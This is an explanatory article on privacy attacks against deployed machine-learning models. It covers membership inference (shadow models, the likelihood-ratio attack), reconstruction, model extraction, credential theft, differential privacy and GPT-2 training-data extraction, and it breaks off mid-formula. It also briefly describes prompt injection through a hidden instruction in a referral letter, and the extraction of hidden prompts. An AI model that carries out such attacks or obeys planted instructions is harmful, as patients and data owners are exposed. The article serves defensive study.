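# Inference Attacks and Credential Theft as Threats to Deployed Machine-Learning Models

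## What a deployed model holds and who can reach it

A deployed machine-learning model is a program that learned its behaviour from data and now answers requests from people or other software. A thief may want the traces it holds of that data, which can include medical files or private messages, or its weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the program work. An inference attack deduces something hidden about the data or the model from the model's answers. Credential theft is more direct, because the attacker obtains a password or access key from someone authorised to open the files and uses it to copy them. Other attackers instead target the software around the model, such as a chatbot's connection to a company's documents.

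Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, latest edition March 2025), classifies attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems.

### Four layers of a hospital's system

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 200,000 former patients and sells access to other clinics. A doctor at one of them enters a patient's symptoms and test results on a web page. She receives a probable diagnosis, the model's confidence as a percentage, and a short written explanation.

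The training data are the 200,000 records in the hospital's archive. The finished model does not access them, so the service would keep working if the hospital took the archive offline.

The service does need the weights. To produce a diagnosis, the model multiplies the numbers that describe a patient by its weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple functions and repeats these steps many times. Seven billion weights at two bytes each make a 14-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has that file can run the model on their own machines, alter it and query it as often as they like, and the hospital cannot monitor them or switch off the copy.

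The interface, or API (application programming interface), is the program that takes in a request, runs it through the weights and sends back an answer. It also controls how much of the model's output the user receives. The model computes a probability for every diagnosis on its list, and the interface can return all of them, the top diagnosis with a rounded percentage, or just the name of the top diagnosis. Each option gives an attacker less information than the one before.

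The application surrounds the interface and includes the web page, the accounts and permissions, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every question), and any tools and documents the model can use. The hospital's application includes a search engine for treatment guidelines and referral letters. When a doctor asks a question, the search engine finds relevant passages, and the application adds them to the model's input. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model quote a letter that was not in its training data.

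These layers can overlap. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, divides a system into a training environment and an operation environment, and assumes that developers periodically train the model further on data from its daily use. If the hospital does that, the symptoms a doctor types today may be part of the training data next month.

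### Why weights can betray a single patient

Training is a search for weights that make few errors on the training records. Write *x*ᵢ for the symptoms and test results of patient *i*, *y*ᵢ for the true diagnosis, and *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) for the prediction of a model with weights *w*. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is, and training reduces the average over all *n* patients:

L(*w*) = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ ℓ( *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ )

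Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower L, a sum with one term for each patient. For common illnesses this does not harm anyone's privacy, because weights that capture the general pattern of pneumonia lower thousands of terms at once. But if a woman's disease occurs only once in the archive, no general pattern covers her, and training can lower her term only by fitting her particular combination of symptoms. Afterwards the model might give her true diagnosis a probability of 95 per cent, where the same model trained without her record would have given it 10 per cent. That gap is what the model memorised, and it lies in how the model responds, so her name would not be found in the weights file.

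Even carefully trained models can memorise training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who showed that neural networks can memorise even randomly selected datasets, and Feldman, who showed that a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases. Developers can limit memorisation, as Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend, but Feldman's result implies that this would make the hospital's model less accurate, probably most of all for patients with rare diseases.

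### What each person can see

The people around the hospital's system differ widely in what they can reach without breaking any rule.

| | Training records | Weights | Interface | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing without an account | The login page |
| Customer (a doctor at a clinic) | Nothing | Nothing | Own questions and the answers | The web page, and documents open to her account |
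| Developer at the hospital | Often all of them | Can run, change and copy the file | Full answers, settings and logs | Code, system prompt, keys |
| Cloud administrator | Stored copies, unless encrypted | Stored file, and the copy in a running server's memory | Traffic and logs on the servers | The machines it runs on |

The entries in the administrator's row depend on the contract and on who holds the encryption keys. If the hospital keeps the keys, the cloud company's staff cannot read the stored files, but an ordinary server still has to decrypt the weights in memory to run the model.

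Researchers describe these differences by how much the attacker knows. The doctor has black-box access, meaning she can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that exist for normal use. They define white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and grey-box access as anything in between. By this NIST definition, a thief who has copied only the weights file is a grey-box attacker. Other sources use the terms more loosely. *Input Extraction*, a page by the American research organisation RAND, applies "white-box" to anyone with full access to a model's internals.

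Some forms of black-box access give users more information or control than others. Some interfaces to language models return the probability of each word along with the text, or let the customer adjust how randomly the model picks its words. Both features have legitimate uses but also help attackers.

### Two meanings of "inference"

Engineers call running a trained model "inference", so the server that computes a diagnosis when the doctor presses the button is an "inference server". In "membership inference", the word means deduction. Both senses appear in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, which lists "Infer Training Data Membership" under "Exfiltration via ML Inference API", according to the comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues. NIST's term "inference-time attacks" uses the engineers' sense and refers to attacks on a model in operation, many of which involve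 no deduction.

### The attacks in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage a system's availability, the integrity of its output, or privacy. For generative models they add misuse. Privacy here covers both a company's secrets about its own model and the personal data of people in the training set, so it includes every kind of inference attack.

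In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can reveal sensitive information even though the attack recovers no more of the record itself. For example, if a hospital trained its model only on the files of patients with one rare disease, an attacker who finds that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns her diagnosis.

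Data reconstruction goes further and recovers the content of records. The idea predates current models and applies even to plain statistics. Suppose the hospital's website gives the number of HIV-positive patients in any group a visitor selects. A visitor can request the count for everyone born in 1961, then for the same group without one woman he knows, and subtract to learn whether she is HIV-positive. Dinur and Nissim, who introduced reconstruction attacks, recovered individual data from linear statistics, of which such counts are a simple case. Their original method needed an exponential number of queries, which later researchers reduced to a polynomial number. The US Census Bureau tested reconstruction on its own data, and the test led it to use differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise, in the 2020 census.

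Reconstruction attacks on trained models have come closer to real records in some experiments than in others. Fredrikson and colleagues' "model inversion" produces a representative of a class, something like a typical diabetic patient, but cannot directly recover the training records. Haim and colleagues reconstructed training examples from the parameters of a two-class network, so a stolen weights file could expose the hospital's patients too. For generative models, the usual term is training-data extraction, in which the attacker prompts the model until it outputs memorised text or images.

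Property inference concerns the training set as a whole. A competitor might want to know what share of the hospital's records came from patients with alcohol dependence, a figure the hospital never meant to publish. In the method Kiribuchi and colleagues describe, the attacker trains imitation models, some on data with the property and some on data without it. He extracts features from each model, such as its parameters or outputs, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. He then applies the classifier to the same features of the hospital's model to infer whether its training data had the property. Chaudhuri and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues cite, recovered the exact fraction of records with a property, using records they had planted in the training data.

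In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its architecture or weights, or to build an imitation that behaves similarly. Building an imitation closely resembles distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish the two by intent and legitimacy. Many providers forbid customers to distil their models, so the same API traffic can be routine engineering or an attack, depending on whose model it is and what the contract allows.

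Training records and model weights need separate protection, as differential privacy illustrates. Applied during training, it limits how much any one record can influence the finished model, which bounds what membership inference and reconstruction can achieve. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model. Several groups also found it ineffective against property inference.

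One attack can also help with another. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks by direction, from model to data or from model to model, and trace the links between them. An attacker who has extracted a model can then recover training data from the copy. Training-data extraction can also rely on membership inference. The attacker generates a large amount of text with the model, then tests which pieces were in its training data.

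Different reports can use the same name for different attacks. RAND uses "model inversion" for the recovery of what users type into a model, which in the hospital's case would be the doctor's questions about her current patient. NIST uses it for the recovery of training data. A reader comparing two reports has to check what the attacker obtained in each to know whether they describe the same attack.

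### Credentials and phishing

A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a session cookie, which is a small file that keeps a user logged in to a website. Phishing means deceiving a person into giving up a credential or running the attacker's program. At the hospital, for example, a developer might receive an email that seems to come from the cloud company, follow the link to an imitation of the login page and type her password. The attacker could then log in as her, open the storage folder with the weights and download 14 gigabytes without ever querying the model.

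Neither guide covers this case. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, and Kiribuchi and colleagues exclude the theft of a model through unauthorised access unless it interferes with processes specific to AI. The division is reasonable, because a stolen password works the same way on a payroll system. But anyone who uses either scheme to count attacks will have no category for the phishing of a developer.

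### Application-level attacks, with two hard cases

An application-level attack targets the software around a model (its prompts, tools, connected data, interfaces and permissions) rather than its weights or training data. The best-known technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the model reads. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. For example, a referral letter in the hospital's system could contain a hidden instruction to send the other letters to an outside address.

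When classifying a new incident, it helps to separate how the attacker got in from what they reached. Credential theft and prompt injection are ways in. The training data, the weights and the application are targets, and the same way in may lead to any of several targets.

The hospital's assistant could leak a confidential referral letter if the application copies it from the connected database into the model's input while answering a doctor who has no right to see it. Private text also comes out of the model in training-data extraction, but the hospital can distinguish the two by deleting the letter from the database. If the leak then stops, with the weights unchanged, the fault was in the application. If the model had memorised the letter in training, deleting the original would not stop the leak, and the hospital would have to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the text.

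Vassilev and colleagues discuss memorised training data and text from connected documents in one section, under a single official identifier for data extraction, so readers of an incident report that cites only the identifier cannot tell which of them leaked. Application-level extraction can be very easy. A user may obtain text from a PDF or rows from a database in full by asking for them, and for some combinations of model and dataset, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60 per cent of hidden prompts.

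A stolen API key can also cause confusion because stealing a credential may give the thief access only to a model's interface. Suppose a clinic's programmer leaves the clinic's key in public code and a stranger finds it. He can now query the hospital's model at the clinic's expense, but only with a customer's permissions. He does not have the weights, and if the hospital cancels the key, he keeps only the answers he saved. Classified by its object, this is an application-level attack, and security researchers call it LLMjacking when the stranger uses the key to run language models at someone else's expense. While the key works, he has black-box access and could attempt membership inference or model extraction, which would be a further attack. The result depends on the key's permissions, and would be different if the key opened the hospital's storage folder. News reports tend to use "API key"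 or "access token" for both kinds of key.

### What "rare" can mean

The claim that inference attacks or thefts of weights are rare may mean that few attackers try them, that few attempts succeed, or that few victims notice. An empty incident register is consistent with all three, but they call for different responses. If attackers seldom try because easier targets exist, the risk could grow once those targets are better protected. If they try and fail, the defences are working. If they succeed unnoticed, the register is a poor measure of how often attacks happen.

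Experiments can show whether an attack would succeed, but not how often anyone attempts it. Incident records include only what somebody noticed and chose to report. A membership test is hard to spot in the hospital's logs because it consists of a patient description followed by a diagnosis, like the service's normal traffic, and no file is taken. An attacker who phishes the developer leaves records of a login and a large download, which a security team can look for, although the login itself is valid.

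NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its report found that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators also struggle to reproduce incidents, because a model can give different outputs under similar conditions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to examine how logging should change. The workshop's examples did not include membership inference, but an attack that consists of ordinary questions should be at least as hard to detect as one that has to insert instructions.

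## Membership inference: testing whether a record was in the training data

To test whether someone's record was in a dataset, an attacker needs the record and some output that depends on the data. Geneticists learned in 2008 that published averages can serve as that output, and later attacks on trained models use similar reasoning.

### The precedent in genetics

Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. Until 2008, many studies published the frequency of each variant among their participants, partly because averages over a large group seemed to hide the individuals in it.

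Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, found a way to undo this. Suppose the attacker already holds a woman's DNA profile. At SNP number *j*, let *Y*ⱼ be the frequency of a variant in her own DNA, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because she has two copies of the position. Let *M*ⱼ be its frequency in the study group and *P*ⱼ its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The attacker computes

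Dⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *P*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|

which is positive when she is closer to the study group than to the reference population. Say she carries a variant on both copies and its frequency in the population is 30 per cent. If she is one of 100 participants and the other 99 match the population, the study's frequency is 30.7 per cent, and Dⱼ is 0.007. Chance differences between the two groups would drown so small a shift at any one SNP. But the test statistic averages over all *s* SNPs:

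T = √*s* · mean(D) / SD(D)

With 500,000 SNPs, √*s* is about 700, and the small shifts add up to a clear signal.

Homer and colleagues tested this on real DNA mixed in known proportions. They identified every contributor to mixtures of 41 to more than 200 people, with no false positives. In mixtures of only two people, the test also picked out close relatives of the contributors, so an attacker may be able to use a parent's DNA instead of the target's. Since the method needs only frequencies, they concluded that summary statistics do not hide who took part in a study.

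The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hosted many of these statistics. NIH (2008) announced that it had removed the aggregate files from the public part of its databases on 25 August, four days before the paper's publication date, though researchers could still apply for access. NIH pointed out that an attacker would first need a profile of at least 10,000 SNPs from the target, and would then learn only which group the target belonged to. If the group consists of patients with a particular disease, however, membership reveals the target's diagnosis.

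Ten years later, on 1 November 2018, NIH restored open access to the summary results of most studies but kept the restrictions for those with particular privacy concerns (NIH, 2018). Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, a blog post he co-wrote as director of NIH's genome institute, gave studies of isolated populations and stigmatising traits as examples. NIH knew of no reported case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, apart from the research that showed it was possible. This is only limited evidence that the risk is low, because someone could download a public file and run the test at home without anyone knowing.

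### Shadow models

An attacker can query a deployed classifier even if no averages are published, and its predictions tend to have higher confidence on its training records than on new ones. If the hospital's model gives a prediction with 95 per cent confidence for a neighbour's record, that alone is weak evidence that the record was in the training data, because the confidence may be as high for any patient with an obvious illness. The attacker also needs practice cases in which he knows what was in the training data.

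Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, obtained such cases by training imitations of the target, which they called shadow models. To use this method against the hospital, an attacker would collect patient records that resemble the hospital's and train a shadow model on some of them, ideally with the same software or cloud service the hospital used. The attacker would query the shadow model with its own training records and label the answers "in", then query it with an equal number of records left out of its training and label those answers "out". After doing this with several shadow models, the attacker would train another classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" answers from "out" answers. The attacker could then submit the neighbour's record to the hospital's real model and pass the answer to the attack model. Shokri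 and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each class, because the pattern of probabilities depends heavily on the true class.

The attacker may not have any real patient records. Shokri and colleagues showed that he can generate synthetic ones by querying the target model. He starts with a random record, changes a few features at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the model's confidence in a chosen class. Records that the model classifies with high confidence should be statistically similar to its training data. This search works when a record is a list of yes-or-no features, but it may fail for high-resolution photographs because there are too many possible inputs to explore.

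Researchers tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from the shopping records of 10,000 retail customers. The test sets held equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. For the median class, 94 per cent of the records that the attack identified as members of the Google model's training set were members, and the attack found nearly all the members. The equivalent figure for the Amazon model, built with default settings, was 74 per cent. When the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data, the attack on the Google model reached 90 per cent accuracy.

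Their medical test used records of hospital stays in Texas. A Google-trained model learned from 10,000 of them to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. The attackers trained ten shadow models. For half of the procedures, more than 70 per cent of the records that the attack labelled as training data were in fact training data, and for over 20 procedures more than 85 per cent were. The target model predicted the procedure correctly for 66 per cent of its training records and 51 per cent of new ones. This gap indicates overfitting, which means the model learned peculiarities of its training records that do not hold for other patients.

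Small datasets make overfitting more likely, which is a problem for hospitals. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), a study of AI agents that run membership inference tests on clinical models, notes that small patient cohorts often lead to heavy memorisation. It also cites a result by Yeom and colleagues that bounds an attacker's advantage by the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data.

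### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership test, also due to Yeom and colleagues, needs no shadow models. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and labels the record a member if the loss is below some threshold. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label.

Using a single threshold for all records goes wrong because some patients are easier to diagnose than others. The woman with the rare disease, described earlier, gets 95 per cent for her true diagnosis from models trained with her record and 10 per cent from models trained without it. A man with textbook pneumonia gets 97 per cent from models trained with his record and 96 per cent from models trained without it. If the hospital's model returns 90 per cent for her and 97 per cent for him, a single threshold treats him as more likely to be a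 member, although his score would be about the same either way and hers is close to what models return only when trained with her record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes how early attacks used one threshold for all records, and notes that calibrating it to each record greatly improves the results.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built this calibration into a statistical test, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the target record and half without. He notes the probability *p* that each gives to the record's correct label and converts it to

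φ(*p*) = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

The conversion matters because raw losses do not follow a bell curve, while these values roughly do. The attacker can therefore summarise the models that had the record by a mean μ_in and a variance σ²_in, and the others by μ_out and σ²_out. He then queries the real model once, converts its answer to φ_obs, and computes

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

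where N is the height of the bell curve at the observed value. A large Λ means that the answer would be far more typical of a model trained on the record than of one trained without it.

For the woman with the rare disease, the two means are about 2.9 and −2.2. If both variances are 1, an answer of 90 per cent gives φ_obs = 2.2 and a ratio of nearly 12,000. For the man with pneumonia, under the same assumption, the ratio is about 1.05, which is too close to 1 for the attacker to tell whether the man's record was in the training data.

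By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with a given false-positive rate identifies more members than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this test. The full ratio would compare the probability of the trained model if the record was in the training data with its probability if the record was not. Nobody can calculate those probabilities, so Carlini and colleagues replaced the model with a single number, its loss on the record, and assumed that this loss follows a bell curve.

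The attack takes more computation than a threshold on the loss, but the amount is manageable for small models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, each model took six minutes to train, or about 26 hours for all of them in sequence. They put every record in half of the training sets, so they could use the same 256 models to test all the records. A variant that needs less computation trains shadow models only without the target record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing whom to test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, its true-positive rate was at most 20 per cent lower than the full attack's.

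*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes LiRA as widely regarded as the best black-box attack when false positives must be extremely rare. It also reports that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as those that have access to the model's internals, since the loss on a record is the strongest single sign of membership. The paper further reports that the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data closely tracks LiRA's success, so developers can use this ratio as a quick check without running an attack.

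### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers usually score membership attacks as a game. In each round, a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or one from outside it, and accuracy is the share of rounds the attacker guesses correctly. Carlini and colleagues objected that this average may not show whether the attack ever identifies a training record with confidence.

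The loss-threshold attack shows how accuracy can overstate a privacy risk. The attack was about 60 per cent accurate against a CIFAR-10 model. Among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members. Among the 1 per cent with the highest losses, all were non-members. The attack's accuracy therefore came mostly from correctly identifying images that were not in the training data, which does not harm anyone's privacy.

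They proposed a different measure. Fix a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, and ask what share of the real members the attack finds. Measured this way, attacks with similar accuracy can differ greatly:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, after Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
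| Guesses on outliers only, after Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy because it makes confident guesses only about unusual records, yet at low false-positive rates it finds more members than the two attacks above it. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is the harder task, and the models trained on it overfit more. Overfitting does not explain all of the leakage, since at low false-positive rates the CIFAR-10 models leaked more than models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, even though the CIFAR-10 models did far better on new images.

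False positives matter so much because most candidates in a realistic search are not members. Suppose an attacker has a list of a million people and 1 in 1,000 of them was in the hospital's training data. His attack has a true-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It correctly accuses 100 of the 1,000 members and wrongly accuses 999 of the 999,000 others. Of his 1,099 accusations, about 9 per cent are right. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members, the share of correct accusations is

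π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The attack on Google's service looks different in this light. Being right in 94 per cent of accusations, with equal numbers of members and non-members and nearly all members found, implies a false-positive rate of roughly 6 per cent. At 1 member in 1,000, only about 1.5 per cent of the accusations would be right.

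A stricter threshold makes the attacker's accusations much more reliable. On CIFAR-10, LiRA still found 2.2 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent. With the same list of a million people, it would make about 32 accusations, of which 22 would be right. That may satisfy an attacker who wants to expose or blackmail a few patients. The starting odds also depend on what the attacker already knows. If he has seen his neighbour go into the hospital every week, the odds that the neighbour's record was in the training data are much better than 1 in 1,000, even before he runs the attack.

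### Tests on language models

Large language models are harder targets. Developers train them on up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and may use each document only once. Even when Carlini and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 for 20 passes over half of a Wikipedia collection, LiRA identified only 1.4 per cent of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

Most tests on language models report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. The AUROC is also an average over all thresholds, so it has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues criticised.

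*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested existing attacks, using members from the training part of the Pile, a public text collection, and non-members from its test part. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises the attacks' performance as generally weak and often close to guessing. Critics objected that the design deliberately made members and non-members as alike as possible. That objection is strange if one accepts the definition of Carlini and colleagues, in which both come from the same distribution.

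Earlier studies reported much better results, possibly because of how they chose non-members. When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders cannot be certain what it contains. Shi and colleagues therefore treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's training as members and articles from after it as non-members. But a reader can tell from the content alone that an article about an election held after training ended is a non-member. Al Sahili and colleagues describe a check by Meeus and colleagues, who gave several widely used benchmarks to a classifier that only counts words and never queries the language model. The classifier separated members from non-members almost perfectly. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect changes in subject and vocabulary over time, and is little evidence of memorisation unless the attack clearly beats the word counter.

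Weak results could also mean that researchers had tried only weak attacks. Hayes and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by running LiRA against language models of up to a billion parameters. According to Al Sahili and colleagues, strong attacks could succeed, but had limited effect when the model had gone through its training data only once, as is common in practice. The texts most exposed to membership inference were not reliably the ones an attacker could extract. A billion parameters is small by current standards, and an attacker would have to train many reference models of similar size, so the experiment does not show what an attacker with an unlimited budget could achieve against the largest models. Chen and colleagues found many individual texts that were easy to classify even where the average result was poor.

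Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether membership scores help an attacker who has the beginning of a training text and wants the rest. They gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the Pile. The model generated 20 continuations for each passage, and the researchers used a membership score to choose the most likely one, much as earlier researchers had ranked text from GPT-2. Choosing by the probability the model assigned to each continuation recovered the exact next 50 tokens in 50.8 per cent of cases, and the best of ten more elaborate scores did so in 51.0 per cent. Recovery rates were higher for larger models, at 70.6 per cent for one with six billion parameters, but the elaborate scores again added almost nothing.

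Nearly half of the attacker's top choices were therefore wrong, even though the benchmark's designers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract. Membership scores were more useful for deciding which of these choices to trust. Using the best score, the attacker could accept 40.9 per cent of the correct continuations and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Since about half of the candidates were correct to begin with, roughly 89 per cent of the accepted ones would be right. The same false-positive rate would be far too high in a search where only 1 candidate in 1,000 was a member.

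Private data added in later training proved more exposed. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, training them further on emails from the energy company Enron. They then gave the models the text that came before each phone number in the emails. Of the numbers that appeared only once, they recovered 33.5 per cent from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and 44.8 per cent from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B. For numbers repeated five times, the rates rose to 73.6 and 94.4 per cent. The model's confidence also helped to distinguish genuine numbers from false ones, with an AUROC of about 91 per cent for both models. The weak results on pre-training data are therefore no reassurance for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' correspondence.

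Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, train a copy of the target model, whereas the attacks above leave its weights unchanged. They split each candidate text into a beginning and an ending, have the copy write many endings, and use reinforcement learning to reward those that resemble the real ending or one of several decoys taken from other texts. The copy should move towards the real ending more easily if the original model was trained on it. After training, the attacker has the copy write new endings and measures how close they come to the real one. This requires the model's weights, so the attack suits open models and closed models whose weights have been stolen.

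Yin and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.7 per cent over the next best method. On excerpts from books, the AUROC was 78.4 per cent, against 73.6 for a method that compares generated endings without retraining. On scientific papers from the training data of the open model Olmo 3, it was 92.4 against 81.5. In both tests the non-members were newer than the members, so part of the score may come from the difference in dates. On a set of Wikipedia articles designed to reduce that difference, the AUROC fell to 60.6 per cent.

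Their tests that do not separate members from non-members by date are more informative. In one, they randomly split a set of mathematics problems, fine-tuned a model on one part, and tried to tell the two parts apart. Active reconstruction reached 70.5 per cent, while a much older method, which subtracts the loss of a similar model that had not seen the problems, reached 70.3. The older method was slightly ahead on two samples from another model's fine-tuning data. Active reconstruction needs no second model and did better when the problems were paraphrased, but these results do not establish that it extracts much more information from the weights than a well-calibrated loss does.

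### Model inversion

In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and tests whether it was in the training data. It is easy to confuse with model inversion, presented by Fredrikson and colleagues in 2015, which produces something that looks like a record. For example, if a face-recognition model has one class per employee, an attacker can start with a blank image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the model's confidence that it shows Alice. The result combines the features the model associates with Alice across all her training photographs. It may look like her, which can already breach her privacy, but it is not an actual photograph of her. Shokri and colleagues make a related point about attacks that infer a patient's hidden attribute, such as a genetic variant, from a model's output. If the inference relies on a real correlation in the population, it works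 equally well on people whose data the developer never had, so it does not reveal who was in the training set.

### Differential privacy and its price

A developer can try to weaken membership attacks by rounding the model's probabilities or returning only the top diagnosis, but these measures don't guarantee protection. Carlini and colleagues note that better attacks later defeated many informal defences of this kind, and that some attacks need only the predicted label.

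Differential privacy does come with a proof. The developer makes training partly random, usually by limiting how far any one record can move the weights in each step and then adding noise. Call this procedure *A*. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[ *A*(*D*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ *A*(*D′*) ∈ *S* ] + δ

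A small ε means adding or removing one record barely changes which models training is likely to produce. The term δ, which developers set close to zero, allows a small additional difference.

The limit on membership inference follows in two steps. Let *D* contain the woman's record and *D′* lack it, and let *S* be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to accuse her. Then the probability on the left is his true-positive rate, and the one on the right is his false-positive rate. Substituting them gives

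TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The argument makes no assumption about how the attacker reaches his verdict. It holds however many questions he asks and whatever computers he owns, and it would hold if he stole the weights. With δ at 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest share of correct accusations, 1 member in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
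| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148.4 | 14.8% | 12.9% |

LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 would be impossible at any ε below about 4.4. At ε = 8, the upper bound on the true-positive rate exceeds 100 per cent, so it rules out nothing at this false-positive rate. The model might still resist every known attack, but the hospital could no longer cite the proof.

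By the same inequality, protecting a record also limits what the model can learn from it. Suppose that without the woman's record, one training run in 100 would produce a model that recognises her rare disease. With her record and ε = 1, at most about 2.7 runs in 100 can do so. The hospital therefore cannot have a model that reliably learns a disease from a single patient and also hides whether that patient was in the data. Feldman's result on memorisation implies the same trade-off.

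The model loses less accuracy on common illnesses, because the limit loosens as records accumulate. For two datasets that differ in ten records, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1, so the model can learn things from ten patients with the same disease that it could not learn from one. The noise still blurs general patterns and lowers accuracy somewhat for everyone, though less in a large archive than in a small one. A patient with ten visits loses her protection in the same way if the hospital counts each visit as a separate record. To protect her, the hospital has to count all her data as one record, which usually means adding more noise or using less of her data.

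## Extracting training text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, 2020 to 2023

Unlike a membership test, training-data extraction can recover text that the attacker has never seen. Between 2020 and 2023, experiments on two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, showed that this works on large language models. Both models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the methods and definitions from those experiments.

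A language model can do about equally well on its training text and new text overall and still have an abnormally low loss on a few training passages, which an attacker could look for. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. Many researchers had expected large language models to leak very little because they associated leakage with overfitting, and GPT-2 hardly overfitted. Its average loss was only about 10 per cent lower on its training text than on new text.

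### The GPT-2 pipeline

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked. Carlini and colleagues chose it partly because the model and its sources were public, so the experiment would expose few real secrets. OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, so the researchers could not accidentally tailor the attack to it.

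The researchers first generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2, in three equal batches. For the first batch, they gave the model no prompt, and the results were repetitive, including several hundred copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. For the second, they made word choice very random at first and reduced the randomness over the first 20 tokens, so that samples began in many different ways but could still follow a memorised passage to its end. For the third, they prompted the model with five to ten tokens from ordinary web pages.

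Next they ranked the samples by how unusually confident the model was in them. The basic measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

P = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

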